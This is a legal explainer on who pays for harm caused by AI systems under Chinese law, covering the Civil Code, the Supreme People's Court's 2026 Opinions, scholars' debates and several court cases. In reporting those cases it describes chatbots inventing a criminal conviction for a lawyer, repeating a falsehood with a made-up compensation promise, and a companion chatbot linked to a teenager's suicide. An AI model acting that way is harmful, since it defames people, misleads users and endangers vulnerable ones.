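# Liability for AI harms in China: the Civil Code and the scholars' draft AI laws

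## How Chinese law decides who pays for harm

China does not yet have a statute devoted to artificial intelligence, so people harmed by an AI system there claim compensation under general private law, chiefly the Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2021. The Code's last book covers tort, or liability for wrongful harm. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court, the country's highest court, issued the Opinions, 24 articles of guidance for judges who hear AI disputes. The court explained in *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026) that it based them on existing statutes because there was no dedicated AI law.

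Before filing a claim, a victim's lawyer must work out whom to sue and what the client has to prove. With AI, proving the claim is usually harder than deciding whom to sue. The company holds the model parameters, training logs and operating records, as the law professor Sun Haoliang pointed out in Legal Daily's *规则转译* (2026), so an ordinary claimant has little evidence to give the court.

### Three standards of liability

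The general rule is fault liability. Under Article 1165, paragraph 1, of the Civil Code, a person who through fault infringes another's rights or interests and causes damage must pay for it. The victim has to prove the infringement, the damage, the causal link between them, and the fault, which can be intent or carelessness.

Paragraph 2 of the same article covers presumed fault, under which a defendant whom a statute presumes to be at fault pays unless it proves it was not. Article 1166 covers no-fault liability. Where a statute imposes it, the defendant pays whether or not it was at fault.

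The provisions on presumed fault and no-fault liability apply only where "the law" prescribes, and they list no cases of their own, so a judge must find another article that names the situation. Fault liability has no such condition and covers all other cases. Only the legislature can therefore create exceptions to it. A judge cannot reverse the burden of proof just because an AI system seems alarming or the victim's position seems hopeless.

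Article 1202 of the Code is the standard example of no-fault liability. It requires the producer of a defective product to compensate the people whom the defect harms. A defect is, roughly, an unreasonable danger or a breach of a mandatory safety standard. Victims need not prove fault, but they must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, according to *Product Liability and Warranty Litigation in China* by the law firm CMS.

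The presumed-fault rule closest to AI is Article 69 of the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021. It applies to a personal information handler, the organisation or individual that decides why and how to process people's data. If the handling infringes someone's rights in their personal information and causes damage, the handler must pay compensation unless it proves that it was not at fault. The usual argument for presuming fault is that the injured person can rarely see inside the handler's systems. Article 69 is narrow, though. A wrong answer or a failed brake does not infringe anyone's rights in their data merely because the AI system involved processes personal data, as most do.

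A paying customer may also have a contract claim, which according to CMS does not depend on fault either. Generally, only the parties to a contract can bring such a claim against each other, so it does not help a bystander or someone defamed by a stranger's chatbot.

### Developers, providers and users

AI cases involve three kinds of defendant: developers, who build a system; providers, who offer it to others; and users. The exact definitions vary from text to text. Under Article 2 of the Opinions, judges are to divide liability sensibly among the three, taking into account whether a model is general-purpose or specialised, and open-source or closed, because those differences affect how far its risks spread and who can control them. One company often fills two roles, as did a chatbot company that won a case in Hangzhou in January 2026, which had built its own language model and also ran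 the app.

The statutes use other labels. Article 1202 applies to a "producer", Article 69 to a "personal information handler", and the notice rule for infringing online content to a "network service provider". Besides showing that a company developed or provided the AI, the lawyer must therefore show that the company fits the label in the article the claim rests on. That label determines the standard of liability.

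An AI system cannot be a defendant, because the Civil Code recognises only natural persons, legal persons such as companies, and unincorporated organisations. *常见问题解答* (2024), an official question-and-answer paper on AI patents, applies that list to the question of whether an AI system can be an inventor. It concludes that AI cannot hold intellectual property rights because it is not on the list. The Hangzhou court took the same view of a chatbot that had "promised" a user compensation. It held that AI has no civil status and cannot make a legally binding declaration, and that the promise did not bind the company either, according to Zhejiang Legal News (2026).

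The people behind an AI system can still be liable even though the system has no legal personality. Li Jian, who heads one of the Supreme People's Court's civil divisions, told reporters that in copyright cases nobody escapes liability merely because an AI system generated the content. According to Liu Yan (2026), in *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件*, Li said that liability should match a party's duty of care and its ability to control the system.

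### Which texts bind a court

Statutes, the laws that the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee passes, rank first. They include the Civil Code and the Personal Information Protection Law. Judicial interpretations rank below statutes. The Supreme People's Court issues them to set out how courts must apply a statute, and judges must follow them and may cite them as a basis for judgment. The court's 2015 interpretation of the Civil Procedure Law matters in almost every AI case. It requires the party that has to prove a fact to show that it is highly probable, and that party loses on that point if the fact remains unclear after all the evidence.

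The Opinions rank lower. They are a policy document, which the website Supreme People's Court Monitor (2025) treats as a separate type from judicial interpretations. Their number, Fafa (2026) No. 10, shows this, because judicial interpretations carry the prefix Fashi. The lawyer Sarah Zhao, in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, describes the Opinions as guidance on existing law that creates no new law but has significant practical authority. In practice a judge will decide a case under Article 1165 and use the Opinions to work out what fault means when an AI system causes the harm.

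Scholars' drafts of a future AI law have no legal force. A group led from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institute, published a model law in August 2023, and Zhang Linghan, Yang Jianjun and others published a separate draft in 2024. The drafts are relevant because a new statute could change the standard of liability, which the Opinions cannot do.

### Fault as the default for AI

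Article 3 of the Opinions is the central provision on liability. Unless a statute clearly prescribes no-fault liability or presumed fault, the judge must ask whether the defendant was at fault under Article 1165, paragraph 1. Strictly speaking, the Code already led to that result. Sun, in Legal Daily, reads the article as correcting judges who apply no-fault liability too readily. Article 3 also lists factors to weigh in deciding whether someone was at fault and how badly, which the Code does not.

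Some factors on the list concern the system: the setting in which it is used, how autonomous it is, how transparent the technology and the information about it are, what risks it poses, and how widely those risks could spread. For developers and providers, the judge also considers what precautions they took and what was technically possible. For users, the judge considers how far they could foresee and control the harm their use of AI might cause.

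The court did not weight these factors, and some could count either for or against a provider. High autonomy, for example, might excuse a provider that could not predict an output, or it might count against the provider for putting an unpredictable system on the market. Fang Jianzhong (2026), in *用司法为人工智能系牢“安全带”*, broadly welcomed the Opinions but listed the test for fault among the rules that still need to become more workable. That seems right, since lawyers can hardly predict results from these factors until courts have decided a fair number of cases.

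According to Zhao, the court said it based liability on fault because AI and its industry are at an early stage, when excessive liability could discourage innovation. Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University likewise said in CCTV News's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026) that companies need not fear a claim at every step, because without fault there is no liability. The drafters also had a legal reason, which People's Court Daily reported in *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026). They thought that AI is used in so many settings that different cases need different standards, and that the Civil Code requires this.

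The legal reason is stronger than the argument from innovation, which is a policy judgement and leaves the victim to bear any loss that the company does not. The court's adjudication committee, which reviewed the draft, seems to have been uneasy about this. Its members wanted judges to restrain the profit motive of developers and providers, and insisted that companies could not take the gains without the responsibility.

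Scholars disagree about whether the liability standard should depend on how risky the system is. *人工智能应用责任的主体识别与归责设计* proposes that a future AI law impose no-fault liability for high-risk AI, presumed fault for limited-risk AI and fault liability for the rest. The argument for this is that victims of the most dangerous systems would recover their losses and the cost of the technology's risks would be distributed more fairly.

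Hong Wu, in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, argues that labeling AI "high-risk" does not justify no-fault liability. For Wu, legal risk differs from mere danger, and a fault standard allows a closer look at how each party behaved. Xu Rongling (2025), in *人工智能侵权立法中的归责逻辑冲突与矫正*, traces the idea of grading liability by risk to the European Union's regulation of AI and thinks it confuses administrative law with tort. Xu concedes that AI risks can be severe, that those responsible may well escape being sued, and that information about the risks is hard to get. But Xu concludes that regulators should handle most of these risks, and that the liability standard should still depend on what kind of right the victim has lost.

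The concession weakens Xu's case somewhat, since a regulator's fine does not compensate the victim. For now, however, the dispute is one for the legislature. Article 1166 requires a statute, so the Supreme People's Court could not have introduced risk grades through the Opinions. Medical and financial AI stay under fault liability, though on Sun's reading a court can expect a higher level of care in high-risk settings.

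### One loss under each standard

In an invented case, Ms Lin has a heart condition and uses an AI system that analyses her pulse every morning. For a week it displays "normal" when it should have raised an alarm. She sees a doctor too late, and the delay adds 100,000 yuan to her hospital bills. Who pays depends heavily on the liability standard, and which standard applies depends on facts that may have seemed irrelevant to her when she signed up.

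| Facts and legal basis | What Lin must prove | What the company must prove to avoid paying |
|---|---|---|
| The system is an online app, and no special statute applies: fault liability, Article 1165(1) | The infringement, the loss, the causal link and the company's fault | Nothing, though it will contest her evidence |
| The app filed another user's pulse data under her name: presumed fault, Article 69 | That the company's handling of her data infringed her rights in it, the loss and the causal link | That it was not at fault |
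| The system is part of a wristband with a defect: no-fault liability, Article 1202 | The defect, the loss and the causal link | A narrow statutory defence, for example that the defect arose only after the wristband went on the market |

If nobody ever finds out why the system went wrong, Lin will probably lose under fault liability and bear the whole 100,000 yuan. She can show that the readings were false, but that doesn't prove the company was careless. Her best chance is to prove misconduct that doesn't depend on the technical cause, such as skipping tests or ignoring complaints. The stricter standard of care for medical uses would help her do this.

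Under presumed fault, Lin must still prove that the company mixed up the records and that the mix-up led to the false readings. If Lin proves both, the company pays the 100,000 yuan unless it can show that its safeguards were sound, even if nobody knows how the mix-up happened. If Lin can't prove the mix-up, the presumption doesn't apply and Lin loses.

In the wristband case, it does not matter how careful the company was, and Lin does not have to find the faulty line of code. But she must persuade the court that the wristband was unreasonably dangerous and that this danger, rather than a loose strap, caused her loss. The producer pays the 100,000 yuan if she succeeds, but she gets nothing if the court cannot tell which of the two caused the loss. According to CMS, the business bears the burden of proof on the defect when a consumer finds it in durable goods, such as computers or refrigerators,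 within six months of receiving them. This exception might help Lin, though it is open to argument whether a wristband belongs in that group.

The Opinions' rules of evidence also help Lin, without changing the standard. If a company holds the relevant data and refuses without good reason to produce it, a court may accept her claim that the data would count against the company. Cheng Zijiao (2026), in *小螺号｜最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性*, thought that such procedural rules can matter more than the substantive ones if courts enforce them. The court went further in copyright cases. Once the owner has shown that the AI system produced content substantially similar to the protected work, a developer that denies infringement must bring evidence on its training data, the training process and how the model operates.

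Because Lin's claim is not about copyright, she can rely only on the inference a court can draw when a company withholds evidence. If the company hands over every log and its own engineers cannot explain the readings either, the court cannot draw that inference, and under fault liability Lin must pay her own hospital bill.

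## When a chatbot or image generator causes harm

Generative AI systems, which produce text, images or sound on request, cause harm in two main ways. Their output can mislead the user with a false answer, or it can injure someone who never used the system, for example by damaging their reputation. China has a prominent court case of each kind. A court in Hangzhou ruled against a misled user, and a court in Nanjing ruled for a lawyer after an AI answer described him as a convict. Both courts asked whether the company was at fault.

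### The wrong campus and the promise of 100,000 yuan

In March 2025 a man surnamed Liang signed up for a general-purpose chatbot app. On 29 June he asked it about applying to a college, and the answer included false information about a campus. Liang objected. The app generated a reply repeating that the campus existed and offering to pay him 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong. When he pasted in the admissions information from the college's website, the app generated an acknowledgement of the error and a suggestion that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He did, but claimed only 9,999 yuan, according to Zhejiang Legal News.

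CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) dates the ruling against him to December 2025. The lawyer Ivy Liang gives January 2026, but that is too late, because the judgment had already taken effect by 29 December 2025, according to the court notice that CTILS cites.

The chatbot's lack of civil status was only one of the court's reasons for not holding the company to the promise. The company had not used the model as a tool to set or convey its own intentions, and had given no outward sign that it would honour whatever the model generated. Custom and common understanding also gave Liang no good reason to rely on a randomly generated offer. A shop that sets up a chatbot to quote prices and take orders would struggle to use the same defence.

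Liang would have had an easier claim if the app were a product, because product liability does not depend on fault. The court classed it as a service, following the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, rules that seven government agencies issued in 2023. It gave four reasons for keeping product liability out:

- The app had no specific purpose and no workable quality standard that anyone could test it against.
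- The information it generated was not normally highly dangerous.
- The provider could not sufficiently foresee or control the output.
- No-fault liability might burden providers unduly and hold back the industry.

Only the first reason concerns what counts as a product. The other three explain why the court thought no-fault liability would be unwise, and how strong they are depends on the kind of chatbot.

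The court then turned to fault. Liang complained of a lost chance to apply and the cost of checking facts and suing. These are purely economic losses, not injuries to his body, property or reputation, and the court would not infer wrongdoing from them alone. It looked for a breach of a duty of care and described three such duties. A provider must strictly screen out content that the law prohibits. It must warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, with an immediate warning where important interests are at stake. It must also take the technical measures usual in the industry to make answers more reliable.

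Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, explained the difference between these duties in a comment alongside the Zhejiang Legal News report. A provider is at fault if its system generates prohibited content at all, but it only has to make reasonable efforts to keep the output accurate.

The company had put warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface. It also used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents before answering. The court found these measures sufficient. According to CTILS, it thought that checking the accuracy of every answer was not technically possible.

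Liang also failed on damage and causation. He offered no evidence of a loss, and the court found that the false answer had not materially affected his decisions about applying. Either finding alone would have defeated the claim, which weakens this well-known judgment as authority on the duties of care. CTILS notes that the judgment leaves open what a provider owes when a hallucination (a plausible but false output) leads to mental harm or death.

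### The invented conviction

Li Xiaoliang, a lawyer in Nanjing, often searched for his own name. On 25 September 2024 he found that the search engine Baidu was suggesting queries about how long his sentence was and when he had left prison. Two days later he sent Baidu a formal letter and complained through several other channels. On 30 September a search for the length of his sentence brought up an "AI smart answer" stating that he had received three years for causing an explosion. A photograph of him in his lawyer's robes appeared next to it.

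None of this was true. Baidu later explained that its model had matched Li's photograph to a source about someone else with the same name, according to Red Star News (2026). A differently worded question had produced a correct answer that described him as a practising lawyer with no record of imprisonment.

Baidu argued that it could not have foreseen the error with the technology of the time, that the search terms had prompted it, and that the law should protect neutral technology providers. Li replied that he had only clicked on searches that Baidu suggested. The trial court found that Baidu had infringed his right to reputation, and the Nanjing Intermediate People's Court upheld the judgment. The photograph made clear whom the text was about, and Baidu's own system had combined the two. Workers' Daily (2026) reports that the appeal court treated Baidu as the producer and publisher of the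 answer, with a heightened duty to review it and guard against risks. The search suggestions did not count as infringement.

Li had asked for an apology displayed on Baidu's home page for eight months, 150,000 yuan for lost working time, and damages for emotional harm. The courts ordered Baidu to apologise in writing but awarded him no money. They took into account that the technology was young and that Baidu had taken remedial steps, according to Legal Daily's survey of reactions to the case. Baidu missed the ten-day deadline and apologised only after Li applied for enforcement. It has also asked for a retrial, and in late September 2026 Li did not know whether a court would grant one.

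The Nanjing and Hangzhou rulings are compatible. Li suffered harm to reputation, a right enforceable against anyone, while Liang alleged economic loss but could not prove it. False claims that someone has a criminal conviction are also a narrow and obvious category of error, so a provider can take precautions against them without checking every answer. In Legal Daily, Xu Minchuan of Southeast University argued that hallucination is a known, built-in risk of language models, and that a company able to prevent a high-risk falsehood cannot excuse itself by calling the technology uncontrollable. Zhang Linghan and other academics suggested checking statements about crimes against authoritative databases or several sources. MLex's *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (2026) also interprets the ruling as holding providers accountable without imposing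 strict liability.

People who publish AI output can be liable too. In a case reported by the Beijing Internet Court (2026), a man asked an AI system for a video script about a livestreamer's death. The script accused the streamer's team of pressing for more broadcasts when doctors had advised rest. The man submitted a screen recording to show that the AI had written the script from online reports. The court still held him liable to the streamer's agency because he had neither named nor checked the sources. It ordered him to apologize and pay some compensation.

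Some earlier cases concerned copyright. In the 2024 rulings on Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, courts held platforms liable for letting users upload pictures to train models that then generated lookalikes. Ivy Liang describes this as contributory infringement, meaning that the platform helped its users infringe. This description fits cases where users supply the pictures, but it fits Baidu's answer about Li less well, since no user had asserted that he was a criminal.

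### Notice under Article 7

Article 7 of the Opinions covers both situations. In the first, the system by itself generates content that infringes someone's reputation, privacy or another personality right, the Code's term for rights attached to the person. If the victim notifies the provider and the provider does not promptly take necessary measures, such as stopping the system from generating the content, the provider is liable for the resulting damage.

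In the second situation, a user maliciously gets the system to produce harmful content, for example with prompts designed to produce a smear. The user is liable. Once notified, the provider must promptly stop generating the content, block the prompts that produce it, or take other necessary measures. If it doesn't, the victim can claim against both the user and the provider under Article 1195 of the Civil Code, the notice rule.

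A notice must include the victim's true identity and preliminary evidence of the infringement. In practice, the victim should save a dated screenshot, because the system may not produce the same answer again.

The legislature wrote the notice rule for material that users upload and platforms store. A victim sends the link, and the platform deletes the page. Sun explains that a chatbot's infringing text does not exist until the model generates it, so there may be no link to send and nothing to delete. The Opinions therefore do not require a web address, and the provider's task is to prevent the output from recurring.

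Zhou Jiahai, who heads the Supreme People's Court's research office, also explained why providers need not screen everything in advance. According to Cheng Zijiao, Zhou said that providers cannot know what users will type and that there is too much output to check piece by piece.

Stopping a model from repeating a claim is harder than deleting a post, because the claim can come back in different words. When Red Star News asked Baidu's chatbot who Li was, the chatbot returned no relevant results, though it answered questions about other lawyers. If that is a deliberate block, it prevents another false claim that he was convicted, but it also removes accurate information about a working lawyer. Li has said he may sue over it. Article 7 gives no guidance on when a measure goes too far.

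Liability for harm before the notice arrives is more uncertain. According to People's Court Daily, the drafters considered generative AI similar enough to ordinary online services to apply the notice rule by analogy. The analogy is convincing for a malicious user, who resembles an uploader, but much less so for content that the system generates by itself, because the provider is not passing on anyone else's statement. Xu Minchuan thought Baidu could not rely on the notice rule for protection at all.

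If notice is always necessary, a provider pays nothing for a first false accusation as long as it reacts quickly. If Article 3 also applies, a judge can find fault in the design or testing that allowed the accusation. The second reading seems better because a policy document cannot narrow the fault rule in the Civil Code, although judges should be cautious about holding providers liable under the heading of Article 7. Li's letter might not settle the question even in his own case, because he sent it three days before the recorded answer appeared.

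Article 1197 is another basis for liability. It makes a network service liable together with a user if the service knows or should know that the user is infringing someone's rights and does nothing, even if nobody has sent a notice. The Opinions have no separate article on this, but People's Court Daily reported that the court's adjudication committee said judges might apply Article 1197 where AI companies ignore obvious infringement. A clear example would be an operator that sees users turning photographs of classmates into pornography with its image generator and does nothing. However, the rule requires an infringing user, so if a chatbot made up a falsehood on its own, a judge would have to extend the rule by analogy or use Article 1165 instead.

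Victims of faked images and voices may need a quick remedy more than compensation. Article 4 of the Opinions confirms that, subject to statutory exceptions, generating and publishing a recognisable digital likeness of someone without their consent infringes their rights. It gives similar protection to voices. Article 8 lets victims ask for an injunction if they have evidence that delay would cause harm that is hard to repair. According to Liu Yan, the court can issue it against the AI provider as well as the user.

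### Fault, or something stricter?

Academics disagree about whether fault is the right standard for generative AI. In an article the Shanghai Law Society published in October 2026, Xu Wei identifies four positions: fault, presumed fault, no-fault liability, and a standard that varies with the setting.

Cheng Xiao supports the Hangzhou court's choice of fault-based liability. He thinks the court's graded duties protect people's rights while recognizing that the model has autonomy and that current technology cannot eliminate hallucinations. A presiding judge at the same court added that a fault standard lets judges adjust the expected level of care as the technology changes.

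Arguments for no-fault liability usually start by treating AI output as a product. *人工智能产品责任的立法更新* (2024) argues that a product need not be tangible, that information from an AI system can be one, and that lawyers must distinguish products from services type by type. It also proposes that courts presume causation in some form. This approach is close to the fourth position because the liability standard would vary with the system.

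Presumed fault is a compromise between fault and no-fault liability. It is appealing because victims cannot see inside the model, which is also the most serious objection to ordinary fault liability.

The Opinions address that objection through evidence rules. If objective reasons prevent a victim from obtaining evidence, the court can collect it or order that it be preserved. Judges must guide the parties on what they need to prove, and can call on technical investigators. These powers add to the inference a court may draw against a company that withholds evidence.

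These rules help most when a victim can identify a particular record, such as a conversation log or the provider's complaint file, and less when the victim does not know what the company keeps. Courts also have discretion over whether to draw the inference. According to Sun, judges who assess AI output as evidence also consider whether repeated tests give consistent results, which could count against the victim of a hallucination that appeared only once.

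Still, the objection is weaker for defamation than for most other harms. The false text and the photograph were on the screen, so Li did not need Baidu's training logs. Once a victim has notified the provider, the notice and proof that the same falsehood later reappeared are enough to make a good case under Article 7. In the Hangzhou case, the provider itself brought evidence of its safeguards. If the alleged fault lies in the model's training or in a safety test that nobody ran, the victim would still struggle to prove it, and presuming fault would help substantially.

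### How much a provider should pay

A victim who proves fault may still recover little. Xu Wei argues that this is generally right, at least for harm that occurs when the system generates the content, because the provider is usually careless rather than malicious and a conversation between one person and a machine reaches few people. Losses and profits are hard to calculate, so courts will mostly have to set a sum at their discretion or rely on statutory damages. Xu Wei thinks the sum should be low and should normally exclude damages for emotional harm.

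Parts of Xu Wei's argument favour victims. Xu would treat a false output as preliminary evidence of damage to reputation and require the provider to show that there was none, for example because its warnings meant that users should not have believed the text. Xu also argues that a provider that ignored a valid notice should pay the cost of further notices, and that courts could award damages for likely future repetitions that the provider could not readily prevent.

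Xu Wei would also limit the provider's liability. If a reader copies a false answer and spreads it, he would hold the reader liable for the additional harm under Article 1175 of the Code, which makes third parties liable for damage they cause. The victim would normally bear the cost of the first notice, because the provider is usually not at fault before receiving it.

The argument about limited reach is persuasive for a private chat but less so for a search engine, which can show the same answer to anyone who enters the query. Li's case also shows a drawback of low awards. He complained, sued, defended an appeal and applied for enforcement, all to get a letter of apology. Few people without legal training would do the same, and a company that expects few claims and small awards has little financial reason to prevent errors.

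Xu Wei, who writes that China does not yet have a judgment on generative AI and personality rights, proposes corrections rather than apologies. Providers would send a correction to users who saw the false content or publish one on a dedicated page. That might have helped Li more, since the people who needed to know the truth were those who had read the answer.

### The companion chatbot

The distinction between service and product is harder to maintain when a chatbot encourages a user to self-harm than when it gets a college campus wrong. In *Determining liability in first AI chatbot lawsuit*, Su considers how Chinese law would treat the death of Sewell Setzer III. Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after long conversations with a chatbot on the companion app Character.AI. His mother sued the company later that year.

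Su thinks a Chinese court could reasonably call such a chatbot a product. The Product Quality Law refers to items processed or manufactured for sale, which in Su's view need not be physical objects. The developer designs a persona, adapts it to the user and distributes it commercially. No-fault liability would also encourage companies to consider vulnerable users. But Su accepts that the Interim Measures make this classification difficult, even though administrative rules should not directly decide a civil case.

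The Hangzhou court's reasons for rejecting product liability look weaker here. A companion app has a fairly specific purpose, and conversations with a distressed child can endanger life. The provider cannot predict every sentence, but it chooses the persona, decides whether to admit minors, and can build in a response to signs of crisis. Only the concern about burdening the industry applies fully, and that is a weak reason to deny a bereaved family the easier product liability claim. A judge would still have to apply a statute about manufactured items to a conversation.

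If the chatbot still counts as a service, the family must prove that the provider was at fault. Article 7 would be of little use, because the user is the one in danger and is unlikely to send the provider a notice in time. The family would do better to argue that the provider failed to build adequate safeguards. The Hangzhou judgment supports this argument. According to CTILS, the court said that health care, psychological counselling and emotional companionship call for higher technical standards and special safety measures.

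Su goes further and treats the protections that Character.AI added after the death, including hourly usage reminders, as in effect an admission of earlier negligence. That inference is risky because a company can improve a system that was already adequate by the standards of the time, and it may hesitate to do so if every improvement becomes evidence against it. The family would have a stronger case if it showed that similar safeguards were already common elsewhere. It would also have to prove that the conversations caused the death, which is difficult where other pressures were present.

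Xu Wei distinguishes between AI that is part of a physical device and AI that is not. If a chatbot on a phone induces someone to self-harm, the case falls within the debate over generative AI. If the same model is part of a physical device, such as a humanoid robot, product liability generally applies. Courts can apply this distinction easily, but under it a child's family could have a no-fault claim over a talking toy and yet have to prove fault over an app that produced the same words.

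## When the AI is part of a car, robot or device

Someone hurt by a car, a robot or another device can rely on the no-fault rule in Article 1202 of the Civil Code, so the main question is whether the device was defective. The law on defects is based on goods such as kettles and brakes, which change little after leaving the factory except through wear, but an AI system may learn new behaviour or receive new software after it is sold.

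### What counts as an AI product

Cars and robots clearly count as products under the Product Quality Law, which contains the detailed rules on producers' liability. The Opinions define AI products, which Sun describes as AI carried in a physical object, such as a self-driving car. Sun applies product liability to them because they directly affect people's physical safety and property, while generative AI mainly produces digital information.

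That reason concerns danger, but an app that reads X-rays can miss a tumour as easily as an X-ray machine that contains the same model. Zheng Zhifeng argued in a 2024 article that a product need not be tangible, which would make it easier to treat the app and the machine alike.

### Finding a defect

Article 46 of the Product Quality Law defines a defect as an unreasonable danger to people or to other people's property. If a national or industry standard protects health and safety, a product that does not meet it is defective.

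China's mandatory national standard for driver assistance, GB 47955-2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to National Business Daily (2026). If a car fails a standard that applies to it, the victim need not argue that the danger was unreasonable. The effect of passing is less clear. The better view is that it helps the producer but does not rule out an unreasonable danger, because the drafters of a standard can test only for dangers they have thought of, and a car on the road meets far more situations than that. Read literally, however, Article 46 would make a car that passes free of defects.

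For AI products, the Opinions direct judges to consider the product's nature and use, its ability to learn by itself, and how much the user can control it. A robot that lifts hospital patients should presumably be safer than one that sweeps floors. The less a user can intervene, the more safety depends on the design. The ability to learn is harder to apply because it makes some unexpected behaviour inevitable, which might excuse the producer, but also gives the producer a reason to build in firm limits. Zheng would also have judges consider the product's instructions, its updates and the influence of other products.

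*Product Liability and Safety 2026* (Dai, Li and Yuan, 2026) describes a case in Jiangsu province about an automatic emergency braking system that could not detect certain targets in some situations. The user manual clearly warned of this, and the Taizhou Intermediate People's Court held that a technical limit clearly disclosed to users was not an unreasonable danger. That is fair to a buyer who had the manual, but much less so to a cyclist whom the system fails to detect, because the cyclist never saw the warning and could not have chosen a different car.

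Some AI errors cannot be traced to a specific flaw. Suppose a warehouse robot stops for people ten thousand times and then drives into a worker. Its sensors work, and the engineers find no programming mistake, because the robot's behaviour comes from training rather than written rules. The worker does not have to identify a flaw, because the legal test is whether the robot was unreasonably dangerous, but one accident does little to prove that it was.

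The worker could compare the robot's accident rate with that of similar machines or human drivers, or show that a cheap emergency stop would have prevented the collision. The Product Quality Law does not specify a comparison, and the choice can decide the case. For example, a self-driving car might crash less often than human drivers but still hit an obstacle that any attentive person would have avoided.

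### Damage, causation and the choice of defendant

Damage, which includes death, injury and harm to property, is usually the easiest element to prove. Article 41 of the Product Quality Law excludes damage to the defective product itself, but a buyer can claim for that too under a 2024 judicial interpretation of the Civil Code. If a robot catches fire and damages its owner's kitchen, the owner can therefore claim the price of the robot as well as the cost of repairing the kitchen.

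Causation is harder to prove when a person acts between the machine's error and the injury. Zheng distinguishes AI that assists people from AI that replaces them. If a doctor follows a device's wrong suggestion, the producer may argue that the doctor's decision, not the device, caused the harm. That argument is much weaker if the device injects the drug by itself. Victims currently have to prove causation. Zheng favours a presumption of causation, which would help victims who can prove a defect but cannot reconstruct what the system did.

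Under Article 1203, the victim can claim from the producer or the seller. This choice helps when a foreign company made the robot and a shop in the victim's city sold it, because the victim can sue the shop instead. A seller that pays for a defect the producer caused can recover the money from the producer, and a producer that pays can recover from the seller if the seller's fault created the defect. If a carrier or warehouse is to blame for the defect, Article 1204 lets whichever of the two paid recover from that third party.

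If a defect endangers people or property, Article 1205 lets those at risk ask a court to order the producer or seller to remove the danger. For example, if a robot starts to swing its arm unpredictably, its owner can go to court before it hits anyone.

### Products that change after sale

Under Article 41 of the Product Quality Law, a producer escapes liability if it proves any one of three things:

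- It never put the product into circulation.
- The defect did not exist when it put the product into circulation.
- The science and technology of that time could not have revealed the defect.

The first rarely matters for AI, except perhaps when someone steals a prototype. The second is difficult to apply to systems that learn. Suppose a household robot learns from its owner's habits to move faster in the kitchen and, eight months after the sale, knocks hot oil onto a guest. The producer could argue that the robot was safe when it left the factory. The guest could reply that it was defective from the start because nothing prevented it from learning dangerous speeds. The guest's argument seems stronger if the producer designed the learning process and could have limited it, and weaker if the owner disabled a speed limit.

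Updates raise a similar problem. If a new version of the software introduces a fault, the defect did not exist when the product was sold. It would be odd to excuse the producer for that reason, since the producer wrote and installed the new version. A court could avoid the problem by treating each update as a new release with its own date. Zheng argues more generally that judges should consider updates and self-learning when they apply this defence.

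Article 1206 also gives producers and sellers duties after the sale. Once they discover a defect, they must promptly stop selling the product, warn users, recall it or take other remedial measures. If they act too late or do too little, they are liable for the additional damage this causes. They must also bear the victim's necessary costs from a recall. A carmaker that can fix a fault overnight with a remote software update will find it harder to justify a delay of several months than one that must replace a metal part.

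Article 1207 adds punitive damages, a sum on top of the victim's actual loss. They apply only if someone died or suffered serious damage to health, and the producer or seller either knew of the defect and still made or sold the product, or failed to take effective measures under Article 1206. The Code refers only to "corresponding" punitive damages and gives no formula. The Consumer Rights Protection Law, which covers businesses that knowingly supply defective goods to consumers, allows up to twice the loss, so a victim who lost 1,000,000 yuan could receive up to 2,000,000 yuan extra.

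Connected products may make it easier to prove that a manufacturer knew about a defect. If a carmaker's servers had already recorded the same braking failure in forty other cars, the company could hardly claim that it learned of the problem from the lawsuit.

### Defects that nobody could have found

The third defence in Article 41 is the most important for AI. It depends on what science and technology made discoverable, so a producer cannot avoid liability merely because its own engineers overlooked a known danger.

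One argument for keeping the defence is that a producer can't prevent a danger that nobody could detect, and can hardly price it either. Without the defence, the first company to sell a new kind of surgical robot would pay for risks that later competitors could learn to avoid. The Supreme People's Court, as Zhao reported, made a similar argument about innovation in favour of fault liability.

The objection is that a producer could invoke the defence after almost any strange decision by a neural network, by arguing that no known test would have revealed the problem. Product liability would then come close to fault liability, and injured people would bear their own losses. A company that sells thousands of robots can spread those losses through prices or insurance much more easily than one injured worker can.

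Zheng would keep the defence but limit its scope according to how risky the AI is, and would require producers to monitor their products after sale. Monitoring answers part of the objection, because a producer that could not have found a defect at first may well find it later from accident reports. Article 1206 already requires a producer to act once it finds a defect. But the first victims would still go without compensation if the defence succeeded against them.

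The outcome also depends on how broadly the court describes the defect. For example, a car might mistake an overturned lorry for open sky. If the court describes the defect as a failure to recognise that particular lorry, the producer may win, because perhaps nobody could have predicted it. But a general tendency to miss obstacles was discoverable, since engineers have long known that image recognition can miss large stationary objects. The broader description seems right because Article 46 defines a defect as a danger, and the general tendency is what makes the car dangerous. The defence would then cover only kinds of failure that nobody had yet seen in any comparable system.

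### Self-driving and driver assistance

Engineers grade driving automation by level. At Level 2, or driver assistance, the system can steer and control speed, but the driver must watch the road at all times. Zhang Ning, a vice-president of the robotaxi company Pony.ai, told National Business Daily that only systems at Level 3 and above count as self-driving.

Under the Opinions, compensation for accidents involving either kind of car follows the Civil Code and the Road Traffic Safety Law. Insurance pays first. For the remainder, Article 76 of the Road Traffic Safety Law makes drivers liable to one another according to fault. Pedestrians and cyclists have stronger protection, but if the motorist's side was not at fault, it pays no more than 10 percent. If a court decides that the person in the front seat of a self-driving car did nothing wrong, an injured pedestrian may need a product liability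 claim to recover the rest.

The Opinions confirm that victims can bring such a claim against the producer or seller when a defect causes the accident. A judicial interpretation on traffic accidents has contained a similar rule since 2012. The more useful provision, on driver assistance, lets the victim claim from both the driver and the producer or seller when a vehicle defect and the driver's fault together cause harm.

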